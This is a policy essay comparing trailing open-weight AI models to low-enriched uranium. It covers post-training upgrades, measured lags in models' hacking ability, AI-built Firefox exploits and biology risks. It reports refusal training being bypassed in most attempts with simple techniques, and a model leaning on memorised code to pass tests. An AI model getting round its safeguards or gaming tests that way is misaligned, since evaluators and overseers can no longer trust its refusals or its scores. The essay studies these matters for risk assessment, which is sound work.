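The forecast date has passed, and the straight line was wrong. On the Intelligence Index, which Dborin's line was about, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). By Raschka's measure, the best open model was 93 days behind on 3 December. That is less than Dborin's flat average of nearly five months, but Raschka used a different index.

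When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points. Willison noted that this was more than Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra had and only three fewer than the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Closed developers then released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and by early December they had regained nearly all of the nine points Moonshot had gained on them.

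## Whether an old release can be upgraded, as low-enriched uranium can

The formula for the relative half-life assumes that a model does not change after release. But anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model further, much as a country with reactor fuel and centrifuges can enrich the fuel. Comparing trailing open models to low-enriched uranium is reassuring only if such upgrades are difficult.

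### The work already done in reactor fuel

An enrichment plant splits uranium into a product that contains more uranium-235 and a waste stream, called the tails, that contains less. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). They use a function that assigns a value to each kilogram of uranium according to its share x of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of tails, the separative work is the increase in total value:

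W = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F).

Holdren points out in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that the separative work needed per kilogram of product depends only on the uranium-235 concentrations in the feed, product and tails, whatever machines the plant uses.

Suppose a country makes one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium in two stages. It first enriches natural uranium, at 0.711%, to 4.5% for reactor fuel and leaves tails at 0.3%. This takes 6.2 separative work units (SWU) per kilogram of fuel. It then enriches the fuel to 90%, leaving tails at natural grade that it can feed back into the first stage. The second stage uses 23.6 kilograms of fuel, which took 147 SWU to make, and requires another 46 SWU. Making the reactor fuel therefore accounts for 147 of the 193 SWU, or about 76% of the work needed for weapons-grade uranium. For uranium enriched to 20%, the share is about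 92%.

| Starting material | Kilograms needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done | Work remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.711% | 218 | none | 193 SWU |
| Reactor fuel, 4.5% | 23.6 | 147 SWU (76%) | 46 SWU |
| Uranium at 20% | 4.6 | 177 SWU (92%) | 16 SWU |

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early because that is when most of the uranium-238 is removed. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 4.5% uranium-235 there are 21, and at 20% there are four.

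In Holdren's own example, enriching uranium to 5% for reactor fuel takes 71% of the work needed to reach 93%. His figure is lower mainly because he also runs the second stage's tails down to 0.3%, which saves fuel but takes more work. He finds that 97% of the work is done at 60%, the highest level Iran reportedly reached before the American strikes of June 2025.

Low-enriched uranium cannot be used in a bomb as it is, but it is close to usable for an owner who can enrich it further. Only a handful of countries control the technology, so a group that stole reactor fuel would have material with three quarters of the enrichment work already done, but no means of doing the rest.

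### The dispute over the 20% line

Uranium enriched to just below 20% may be usable in a weapon without further enrichment. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in the journal *Science* that a practical weapon can be made from uranium at about 12% or more, given enough material. They recommended limiting power-reactor fuel to 10 or 12% or, if reactors keep using anything higher, having governments guard large quantities of it as strictly as weapons-usable material.

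The early history of the 20% line gives them some support. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, recounts it in *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability of High-Assay* (2025). In 1954 an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended a ban on exporting fuel enriched above 20%. He considered uranium enriched to between 10 and 20% insignificant for weapons only if the receiving country held less than a set amount, which fell from 100 kilograms at 10% to 31 kilograms at 20%. The United States later dropped the quantity limit but kept the 20% line.

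Kemp and colleagues suggest that regulators could safely ignore quantity because only research reactors used this fuel, and each held little of it. Many of the power reactors that companies now want to build would each hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms.

The American Nuclear Society (2024) replied that research reactors have used this fuel for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It added that a theoretical chain reaction is far from a working weapon, and that the United States should not change an international threshold alone. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, doubted the formula behind the 12% estimate. They argued that it comes from a different range of enrichments and would make even 6% uranium look usable in a weapon. They also noted that some reactor designs cannot run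 on uranium enriched below 12% and might switch to plutonium, which could be worse.

The safety record is a weak answer to an argument about quantity, because the existing standards date from a time when reactors used small amounts. Maize's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* reports that Kemp and two of his co-authors made this point in January 2025. But their critics have a good case that unclassified approximations cannot settle where the practical limit lies. Both sides accepted the idea of an expert study, and Hruby (2025), in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, said the US nuclear security agency was about to commission one from the National Academies.

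Lyman has meanwhile returned to the older idea of a limit on quantity. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) considers how much of this fuel should require the strictest protection. Demand for the fuel continues, and GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warned in *Nuclear Fuel* (August 2026) that supply might not meet near-term needs.

### GLM-5.3, a new model on an old base

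Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after it released GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3." Developers first pretrain a base model on an enormous amount of text, then use post-training to teach it to hold a conversation or carry out a job. Z.ai kept GLM-5.2's base and repeated only the post-training, on a larger scale. It had published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone modify the model, so another company could legally have tried the same.

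The main method was reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks in simulated workspaces, called environments, and a grader scores the results. Training then makes the successful approaches more likely. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes one task, in which the model had to find out why a machine-learning system was running slowly, speed it up and prove that its output had not got worse. Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them. It trusted a grader only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

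Z.ai published these scores in its model card, *GLM-5.3*. All are percentages except the last row, which is a rating.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (work in a computer terminal) | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.0 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 (a harder version) | 4.6 | 28.3 | 33.7 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 69.7 |
| Toolathlon Verified (use of software tools) | 59.9 | 73.0 | 74.7 |
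| AutomationBench (automation tasks) | 26.2 | 48.2 | 46.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 54.7 | 62.5 | 63.9 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 1508 | 1769 | 1743 |

In every row, the new training closed at least four fifths of the gap to Fable 5, then one of the best closed models, and in three rows GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5. The model's hacking skills also improved, by more than Z.ai had expected, and the company held back the weights for about two weeks of safety testing.

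Z.ai chose the tests and ran most of them itself, but outsiders also found large gains. Artificial Analysis, which produced the GDPval-AA ratings, gave GLM-5.3 60 points on the version of its Intelligence Index then in use, seven more than GLM-5.2 and level with Kimi K3, which has about three times as many parameters. On FrontierSWE, an outside test of difficult software projects, GLM-5.3 ranked second and GLM-5.2 fifth, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

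Other developers have done the same. noze reports that DeepSeek updated its V4 Flash model around the start of August with new post-training but the same architecture, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained Kimi K3.

Such an upgrade delays the fading of a release by an amount that is easy to calculate. If it multiplies the model's task horizon by g, the model's share of the frontier also rises by a factor of g, which makes up for

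D × log₂(g) months

of decline, where D is the frontier's doubling time. At 5.5 months per doubling, an upgrade that doubles the horizon buys 5.5 months, and one that multiplies it by eight buys 16.5. Someone would have to keep finding improvements at the frontier's pace to stop the decline altogether. This is difficult because closed developers apply the same methods to newer bases.

### What an upgrade costs

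*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed ways to improve a model that has already been trained, such as teaching it to use a web browser or having it choose the best of several answers. It expressed each gain as the increase in training computation that would have had the same effect. For most of the methods, that increase was more than fivefold, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

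Reinforcement learning has since made upgrades more powerful, but they also take more computing. DeepSeek built its R1 model in January 2025 from the base version of V3, which it had released the month before. By DeepSeek's account, pretraining V3 took 2.66 million hours of chip time and turning it into R1 took 147,000, or about 5.5% as much. Training an early version of R1 raised the base model's score on a hard American mathematics exam from 15.6% to over 70%.

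Z.ai has given no such figure for GLM-5.3, but the cost of its base can be roughly estimated from GLM-5, an earlier model in the series of almost the same size. According to Business Wire, GLM-5 uses 40 billion parameters for each token and learned from 28.5 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (2.85 × 10^13) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 operations.

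If Z.ai's new post-training took the same share of computation as DeepSeek's, it needed about 4 × 10^23 operations. The true share may well be higher, since Z.ai attributes its gains partly to using more computation at this stage.

Users can also improve a model's results without changing its weights, by letting it reason for longer. GMI Cloud's *GLM-5.3 Ships as the Strongest Coding Model Among Open-Weight Labs* (2026), whose figures match Z.ai's own coding benchmark, reports that GLM-5.3 completed 31.4% of the tasks using about 50,000 tokens each, and 34.5% using 75,000. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so writing 75,000 tokens takes 6 × 10^15 operations. A user could do this about a billion times before matching the computation used in pretraining, although rereading long documents would add to the total.

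But extra reasoning was a poor substitute for better training. GLM-5.2 used 96,000 tokens per task on the same benchmark and completed only 23.4%.

Tools and information can make a larger difference. GLM-5.3 answers 42.3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 62.5% with them, though the two figures come from different testers. In a 2025 study that noze describes, researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to trigger known software bugs. It succeeded 3.45% of the time with the least information about the bug and 17.12% with the most. An old release therefore improves a little, without further training, whenever somebody writes better software around it.

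### What the new training did not add

GLM-5.3 improved most at the kind of work it was trained on. Andon Labs tested it on running a simulated vending business, a task outside Z.ai's focus. GMI Cloud reports that it scored about the same as GLM-5.2 while using half the tokens. On a security company's test for one type of flaw in web applications, its score fell from 26.8 to 23.8, though the company is repeating the test. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, had predicted that the model would be narrower than its American rivals.

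Facts seem harder than skills to add after release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model had 34% accuracy on a test of factual recall, well below other leading models. A model with a search engine can look up much of what it never learned, but search helps less when the knowledge is unpublished or tacit, as in some laboratory work.

GLM-5.3 still cannot see images. When a GMI Cloud employee used it to build a flight simulator, it could not detect errors in the aircraft's appearance. He connected it to a second model that described screenshots. This worked for several hours, until the fixes stopped helping.

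None of this establishes a fixed limit on what the base can do. Two months of extra training raised the Terminal Bench 3.0 score from 4.6 to 28.3, so the first score was far below what GLM-5.2's base could reach.

### Who can do it

The skill and equipment needed to upgrade a model are the closest equivalent to a centrifuge plant. Interconnects argues that Z.ai's gains came mainly from its training environments, its ability to run them at scale and its experience in combining them, none of which a rival can simply copy from a better model's answers. Z.ai had built much of the infrastructure beforehand. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a system that separates the model's attempts at tasks from the training, so neither has to wait for the other.

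Hardware is also a barrier, more so for training a model than for running it. noze mentions software that runs GLM-5.2 slowly on a machine with about 25 gigabytes of memory by loading parts of the model from disk as needed. Conventional full training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 12 terabytes for a model with 753 billion parameters. Training a small adapter takes far less memory but usually changes the model less.

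Public activity around GLM-5.3 is consistent with this. Its Hugging Face page shows 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and only three fine-tuned ones. People may be fine-tuning it privately, but most seem to want to run the model as it is. By contrast, hobbyists have made tens of thousands of adapters for Stable Diffusion and Flux, which are far smaller models.

Small developers can save effort by training an old release on the outputs of a newer model. Open developers may already rely on this method, called distillation, to keep up. DeepSeek tried both reinforcement learning and distillation on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Reinforcement learning alone raised its score on the mathematics exam to 47%, while training on examples generated by R1 raised it to 72.6%. A small old release can therefore gain a lot from newer models, and once a strong open model exists,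 no company can cut off the supply of examples.

These barriers are also getting lower. Interconnects reports that American companies sell training environments to Chinese developers and that a similar industry is growing in China. AI models are learning to do post-training too. On PostTrainBench, which tests whether an AI agent can post-train another model, GLM-5.3 scored 39.8, up from 31.7 for GLM-5.2.

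### How well the comparison holds

Low-enriched uranium is less dangerous because its owner cannot make a bomb with it as it stands, whether or not somebody else has a purer grade. The equivalent for a model is a capability below what a particular attack requires, or c < r(t) in the earlier notation. Open-weight models are often called less dangerous because they trail the frontier, but a model can trail the frontier and still meet that requirement. GLM-5.2 was like low-enriched uranium for the work in Terminal Bench 3.0, where it nearly always failed. It was already good enough for simpler work, however far it trailed.

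The threshold for uranium is also steadier than r(t), which defenders can sometimes raise. But even for uranium, people's skills matter to some extent. Kemp and colleagues worry about uranium enriched to below 20% partly because the computer tools for designing weapons have spread.

An inspector can calculate in advance how much separative work remains, and the result of that work is certain. Neither is true of post-training. Training V3 took about 95% of the total chip time that went into R1, which is close to the 92% figure for uranium enriched to 20%, but nobody could have predicted R1's exam score from that percentage. Z.ai did not foresee how much its own model would improve at hacking, and a different base model might have gained very little.

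The comparison with uranium understates the risk from models because models can be copied. A country that enriches 4.6 kilograms of uranium from 20% to 90% gets one kilogram of weapons-grade material, uses up the original, and must repeat the work for the next kilogram. An upgraded model costs almost nothing to duplicate. If one skilled group improves an old release and publishes the result, everyone else gets the upgrade without needing the skill or computing power to make it. The old limit of 31 to 100 kilograms per country would have no equivalent for files, though a government could limit how many chips people have to run them on.

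A model's capability is also harder to measure than uranium's enrichment. The two sides of the reactor fuel debate disagree about what a bomb-maker could do with 19% enriched uranium, but they can measure a sample and agree that it is 19%. Testers of AI models often cannot agree even on a model's score. GPT-4.1's score on the same set of bugs varied fivefold, depending only on how much the researchers told it.

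A regulator can allow for later upgrades by fine-tuning a model before testing it and by setting the release limit some way below the dangerous level. Kemp and colleagues want a similar margin for uranium. For a model like GLM-5.2, the margin would have to cover at least the capability a competent developer can add in two months, which on some tests is most of the gap to the frontier.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

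*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) rejects the nuclear comparison altogether, for three reasons. AI is useful in nearly every industry, while the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. AI needs no scarce material that a few countries can withhold. And even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, whereas the value of an AI model rises gradually with its performance. The article recommends governance modeled on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for things that many people already have.

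Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) rejects the nuclear model, though it credits the IAEA's inspectors with extraordinary success at keeping civilian material out of weapons programmes.

The argument about scarce material is the strongest, and upgrades make it stronger. AI Frontiers accepts that advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium, since very few companies can make them, but notes that chips can be smuggled and that more efficient algorithms reduce the number needed. A developer that starts from a published base model can also skip pretraining, the stage that needs the most chips. A government that watched only for training runs as large as V3's would have missed the one that produced R1 from V3.

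The point about gradual value is right for economic and military competition. It is less convincing for an attack that depends on one difficult step, which a model either can or cannot help with.

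## Whether defences catch up: hacking and biology

A defence catches up with a released model when it raises the capability an attack requires, r(t) in the earlier notation, above what the model can do. Software makers can do this by sending customers an updated version of their programs, but a biological attack exploits the human body, which nobody can update in this way.

In August 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. By some measures, its hacking skills came close to those of Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model that Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. Events since then are the best evidence so far on whether defenders can prepare in time.

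### How far behind open models are at hacking

In July 2026, AISI published its first measurement of the lag, based on two kinds of tests. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each covering a particular skill such as cryptography or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, and eight need more than ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at every task.

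GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as two closed models released four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second kind of test is a simulated attack on a company. In "The Last Ones", a model starts with a foothold in a network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

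AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gave more weight to the short tasks because it had many more of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because a step is too hard or because the model loses track of a long plan. A human attacker could solve the second problem by taking over the planning.

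Other testers got similar results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and found that open models were about 5.7 months behind the frontier, and that the task horizon for hacking had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The lag equals one doubling, so an open model has about half the frontier's horizon at release.

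That horizon depends heavily on how long the model can work. With two million tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours, and with ten million it had one of 10.5 hours. At Lyptus's doubling time, the increase equals about ten months of progress. If open models gain as much from longer attempts, an attacker who spends five times as much as a defender could more than make up for the lag.

Open models also make attempts cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI's longest runs on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, so an attacker could make more than 40 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model.

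### Kimi K3 and the jump at the frontier

The closed models in these comparisons were all released by February. In April, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability yet, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that the measured lag did not predict whether open models would make the same jumps. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reports a similar jump on Epoch's index of hacking ability, the Cyber ECI, where Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the earlier trend.

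The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the attack "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

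With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it were 10%, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But a real company might notice the first failure and respond. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route to the target. UK AISI / CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if somebody gives it initial access.

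They also used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets credit for the stages it completes. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious stage is running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. The leading models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3's score of 32% would therefore overstate how useful it is to an attacker who needs that stage.

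### The release of GLM-5.3

Three weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company used the two-week delay before publishing the weights to test and strengthen its safeguards, and offered security partners access in stages, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test based on real security flaws, but did less well on other security tests. Z.ai said the model had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 rated medium or high severity and some that were about 40 years old.

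According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. The company argued that maintainers of open-source software and small security teams should have good defensive tools too, and that a few closed developers should not decide who gets them. Critics replied that the safeguards would be hard to enforce once people could download and alter the model. For people who ran it on their own computers, the main remaining protection was its training to refuse.

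That protection was weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers got past it between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the security company Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its tasks.

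Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attacks based on real incidents. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026), but it still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

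Irregular also gave GLM-5.3 open-source code with deliberately inserted flaws. The model's memory of the original code helped it in about 80% of the successful attempts that the researchers reviewed. It reproduced memorised code even when told not to. Such tests can therefore overstate how well a model finds flaws in code it has never seen. Irregular had observed the same behaviour in closed models, so it isn't clear that correcting for it would change the lag.

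The published comparisons give quite different lags:

| Tester | Open model | Closed model used for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | several | the closed trend | 5.7 months |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | under 5 months |
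| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | the closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |
| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.2 | over 8 months |

The Epoch figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and uses the Cyber ECI. The last figure is the time since GPT-5.2, the first closed model in which Irregular had seen similar progress. Fasano and colleagues place GLM-5.3 in the same class as Mythos Preview because both can build complete attacks on their own, but that doesn't mean the two models are equally good at it.

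If Anthropic's comparison is right, defenders had about 4.7 months between the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models in six to twelve months, but GLM-5.3's developer released its weights about three months later.

### When a fix reveals the flaw

In the earlier example of a web server, the maker could repair a flaw before an open model was able to exploit it. But makers keep finding new flaws after the model is released, and attackers can use the repairs to locate those flaws.

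Mozilla develops the Firefox browser in public, so anyone can read a security fix before users receive it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to attack all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacker could read files on a user's computer if the user just visited a web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than 48 hours, and the fastest took 12.

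The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and the fix should make similar attacks harder. Their experiments on Firefox cost over $100,000, much of it for preparation, and they spent about as much on Chrome without success. They triggered no safeguards, although they had described the work as a security exercise.

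A defence therefore has to keep working as software changes. If a published repair waits a week for the next release and an attacker needs two days to exploit the flaw it reveals, users are exposed for about five days. In the web server example, customers had 45 days to install a patch. If the patch revealed the flaw, a customer who waited the full 45 days would be exposed for about 43. Installing the patch sooner would change this figure far more than a faster model would. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which Ament and colleagues think may still be too slow.

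Keeping the source code secret may not help for long. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can use the compiled program to work out what a Windows update fixes, though Ament and colleagues have not tested open models on this.

The jyn.dev post *a year to fix security* reached a similar conclusion after Z.ai released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. Frontier models can find and repair flaws faster than people can, so the hard part is getting the repairs installed.

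### The disclosures of October 2026

In October, software makers and researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began to call the month "Black October". The best known were PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, a service companies use to develop software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to attacks were overstretched. On 29 October, TechCrunch reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals and that hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars.

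None of this shows that open models caused harm. A disclosure often means a defender found the flaw first, and Project Glasswing's partners were searching for flaws with closed models throughout this period. Lambert notes that thieves stole large amounts of cryptocurrency long before GLM-5.3. But if somebody used an open model in an attack, investigators might never find out.

Closed models can also cause incidents. The Next Web reports that when OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, a critic of open releases, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Both could be right, since an open model is useful to Hugging Face's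 engineers but most hospitals have nobody to operate it.

### Whether an open Mythos would have been "fine"

A few weeks before the October disclosures, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made the bolder claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He thought the release would have led to more security incidents and sped up existing trends, but not created a new kind of danger. In his view, GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos in capability, and more than a month after GLM-5.3's release there was little public evidence that much had changed.

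Lambert was responding to warnings made when Anthropic announced Mythos. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model. Anthropic had written that the consequences could be severe if such capabilities spread. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos, with attackers able to exploit nearly all software. Lambert finds Mowshowitz's warning the most reasonable, since companies that run large digital services have experienced some chaos.

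On 30 October Lambert partly retreated from the claim. He still largely stood by it but was nervous about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He said he should have given more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. He had already accepted in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that attacks on computer systems were a far more tangible danger than earlier worries about open models.

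His best argument is that finding a flaw is only one stage of a harmful attack, and each further stage gives defenders another chance to stop it. In the Firefox case, an attacker would also have to get people to visit the page, and then do something profitable with their files before Mozilla fixed the flaw.

But what happened after August is a poor test of what would have happened if Anthropic had published Mythos in April. Defenders had almost five months to prepare for GLM-5.3, and Project Glasswing's partners found and repaired many flaws in that time. If Mythos had been public, attackers could have searched for the same flaws before they were repaired. The mild outcome may therefore be partly due to the restrictions that Lambert considers unnecessary.

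Other evidence supports him. Open-source maintainers had still not fixed most of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, so attackers with GLM-5.3 probably had plenty to find, yet there was no general collapse. Either exploiting flaws at scale is harder than the warnings implied, or GLM-5.3 is less capable than Mythos. Irregular's result of three attacks out of 13 makes the second explanation plausible, in which case an open Mythos would have been worse than the open GLM-5.3.

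Two months is also a short time for harm to show up, since criminals need time to build tools around a new model and victims sometimes discover a break-in long after it happens. Neither side gave numbers, so only a catastrophe could clearly prove either wrong. A forecast of yearly ransomware losses, or of the number of days on which hospitals have to turn patients away, would be much easier to check.

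Scott Alexander predicted on Astral Codex Ten that criminals with open models would do billions of dollars of damage before governments reacted with a ban. The suspected theft from Binance is about that size, so it would be an early test of his prediction if investigators traced it to an open model.

### Biology

In biology r(t) rises slowly, and testers also find it much harder to tell whether a model has reached it, because they cannot ask the model to carry out the attack. They mostly ask it questions that someone doing the laboratory work would need answered, and compare its answers with experts' answers.

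On such tests, open models are close to the frontier, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI also trained a version of that model to be as good at biology as possible, to find out what a skilled attacker could do with the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that this version still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 and was at most slightly better than other open models.

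An independent safety evaluation in 2026 compared Kimi K2.5 with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the leading closed models when Kimi K2.5 was released that January. Lawfare reports that Kimi K2.5 was competitive on structured hacking tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. On questions relevant to biological and other weapons, the evaluators found it about as capable as the closed models and significantly less likely to refuse. GPT-5.2 was less than two months older, so the lag on these questions was shorter than any of the lags in hacking.

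Good answers from an AI model do not necessarily make an amateur competent in a laboratory. A randomised trial in the summer of 2025, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices tasks representing the work needed to produce a virus. Some could use AI models and others only the internet. About 5% of those with AI models and 7% of those without completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

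The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The trial therefore rules out a tenfold improvement for novices using mid-2025 models. It is weak evidence about late-2026 models or people who already have some training.

Removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, could work better as a defence in biology than in hacking. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this on small models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), and the models remained poor at the removed subjects even after 10,000 steps of further training intended to restore the knowledge. The models could still use the information if somebody supplied it in the prompt. Developers could hardly do the same for hacking, because hacking mostly requires the skills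 of a good programmer, which customers want.

### How long countermeasures take

Vaccines are the closest thing biology has to a patch, and Covid-19 shows how fast they can arrive when governments spend heavily. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine almost eleven months later. At the end of 2021, about two fifths of the world's people, and more than nine tenths of those in low-income countries, had still not had a dose.

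The G7 countries have backed a target of 100 days from identifying a new threat to having a vaccine ready for authorisation. Even if they meet it, manufacturers will have to make billions of doses and health workers will have to give them. Work on a specific vaccine also can't start until somebody knows which virus to expect, whereas a software maker can fix a flaw that no attacker has found yet.

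Broader measures, such as ventilation and stockpiles of protective equipment, can start earlier because they do not depend on knowing the attacker's plan. But they take years because they involve buildings, supply chains and laws in many countries.

The formula for the danger period, N + w − P, makes the contrast with hacking clearer. The table uses the 4.7 months that defenders had before GLM-5.3 and assumes they started immediately. The hospital figure comes from the earlier example, and the five-year figure for general protection against pandemics is an assumption.

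| Target | Time defenders need | Danger period with 4.7 months to prepare | With twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server with a known flaw | 2.4 months | none | none |
| Hospital scanners that need replacing | 24 months | 19 months | 15 months |
| General protection against pandemics | 60 months | 55 months | 51 months |

Doubling the preparation time shortens the danger period by about a fifth for the scanners and by less than a tenth for pandemics. In biology, a delay of a few months helps mainly by postponing the danger, and it gives defenders little of the time they need. The web server's result applies only to flaws its maker already knows about. Later flaws expose customers again, but each exposure ends when they install the repair.

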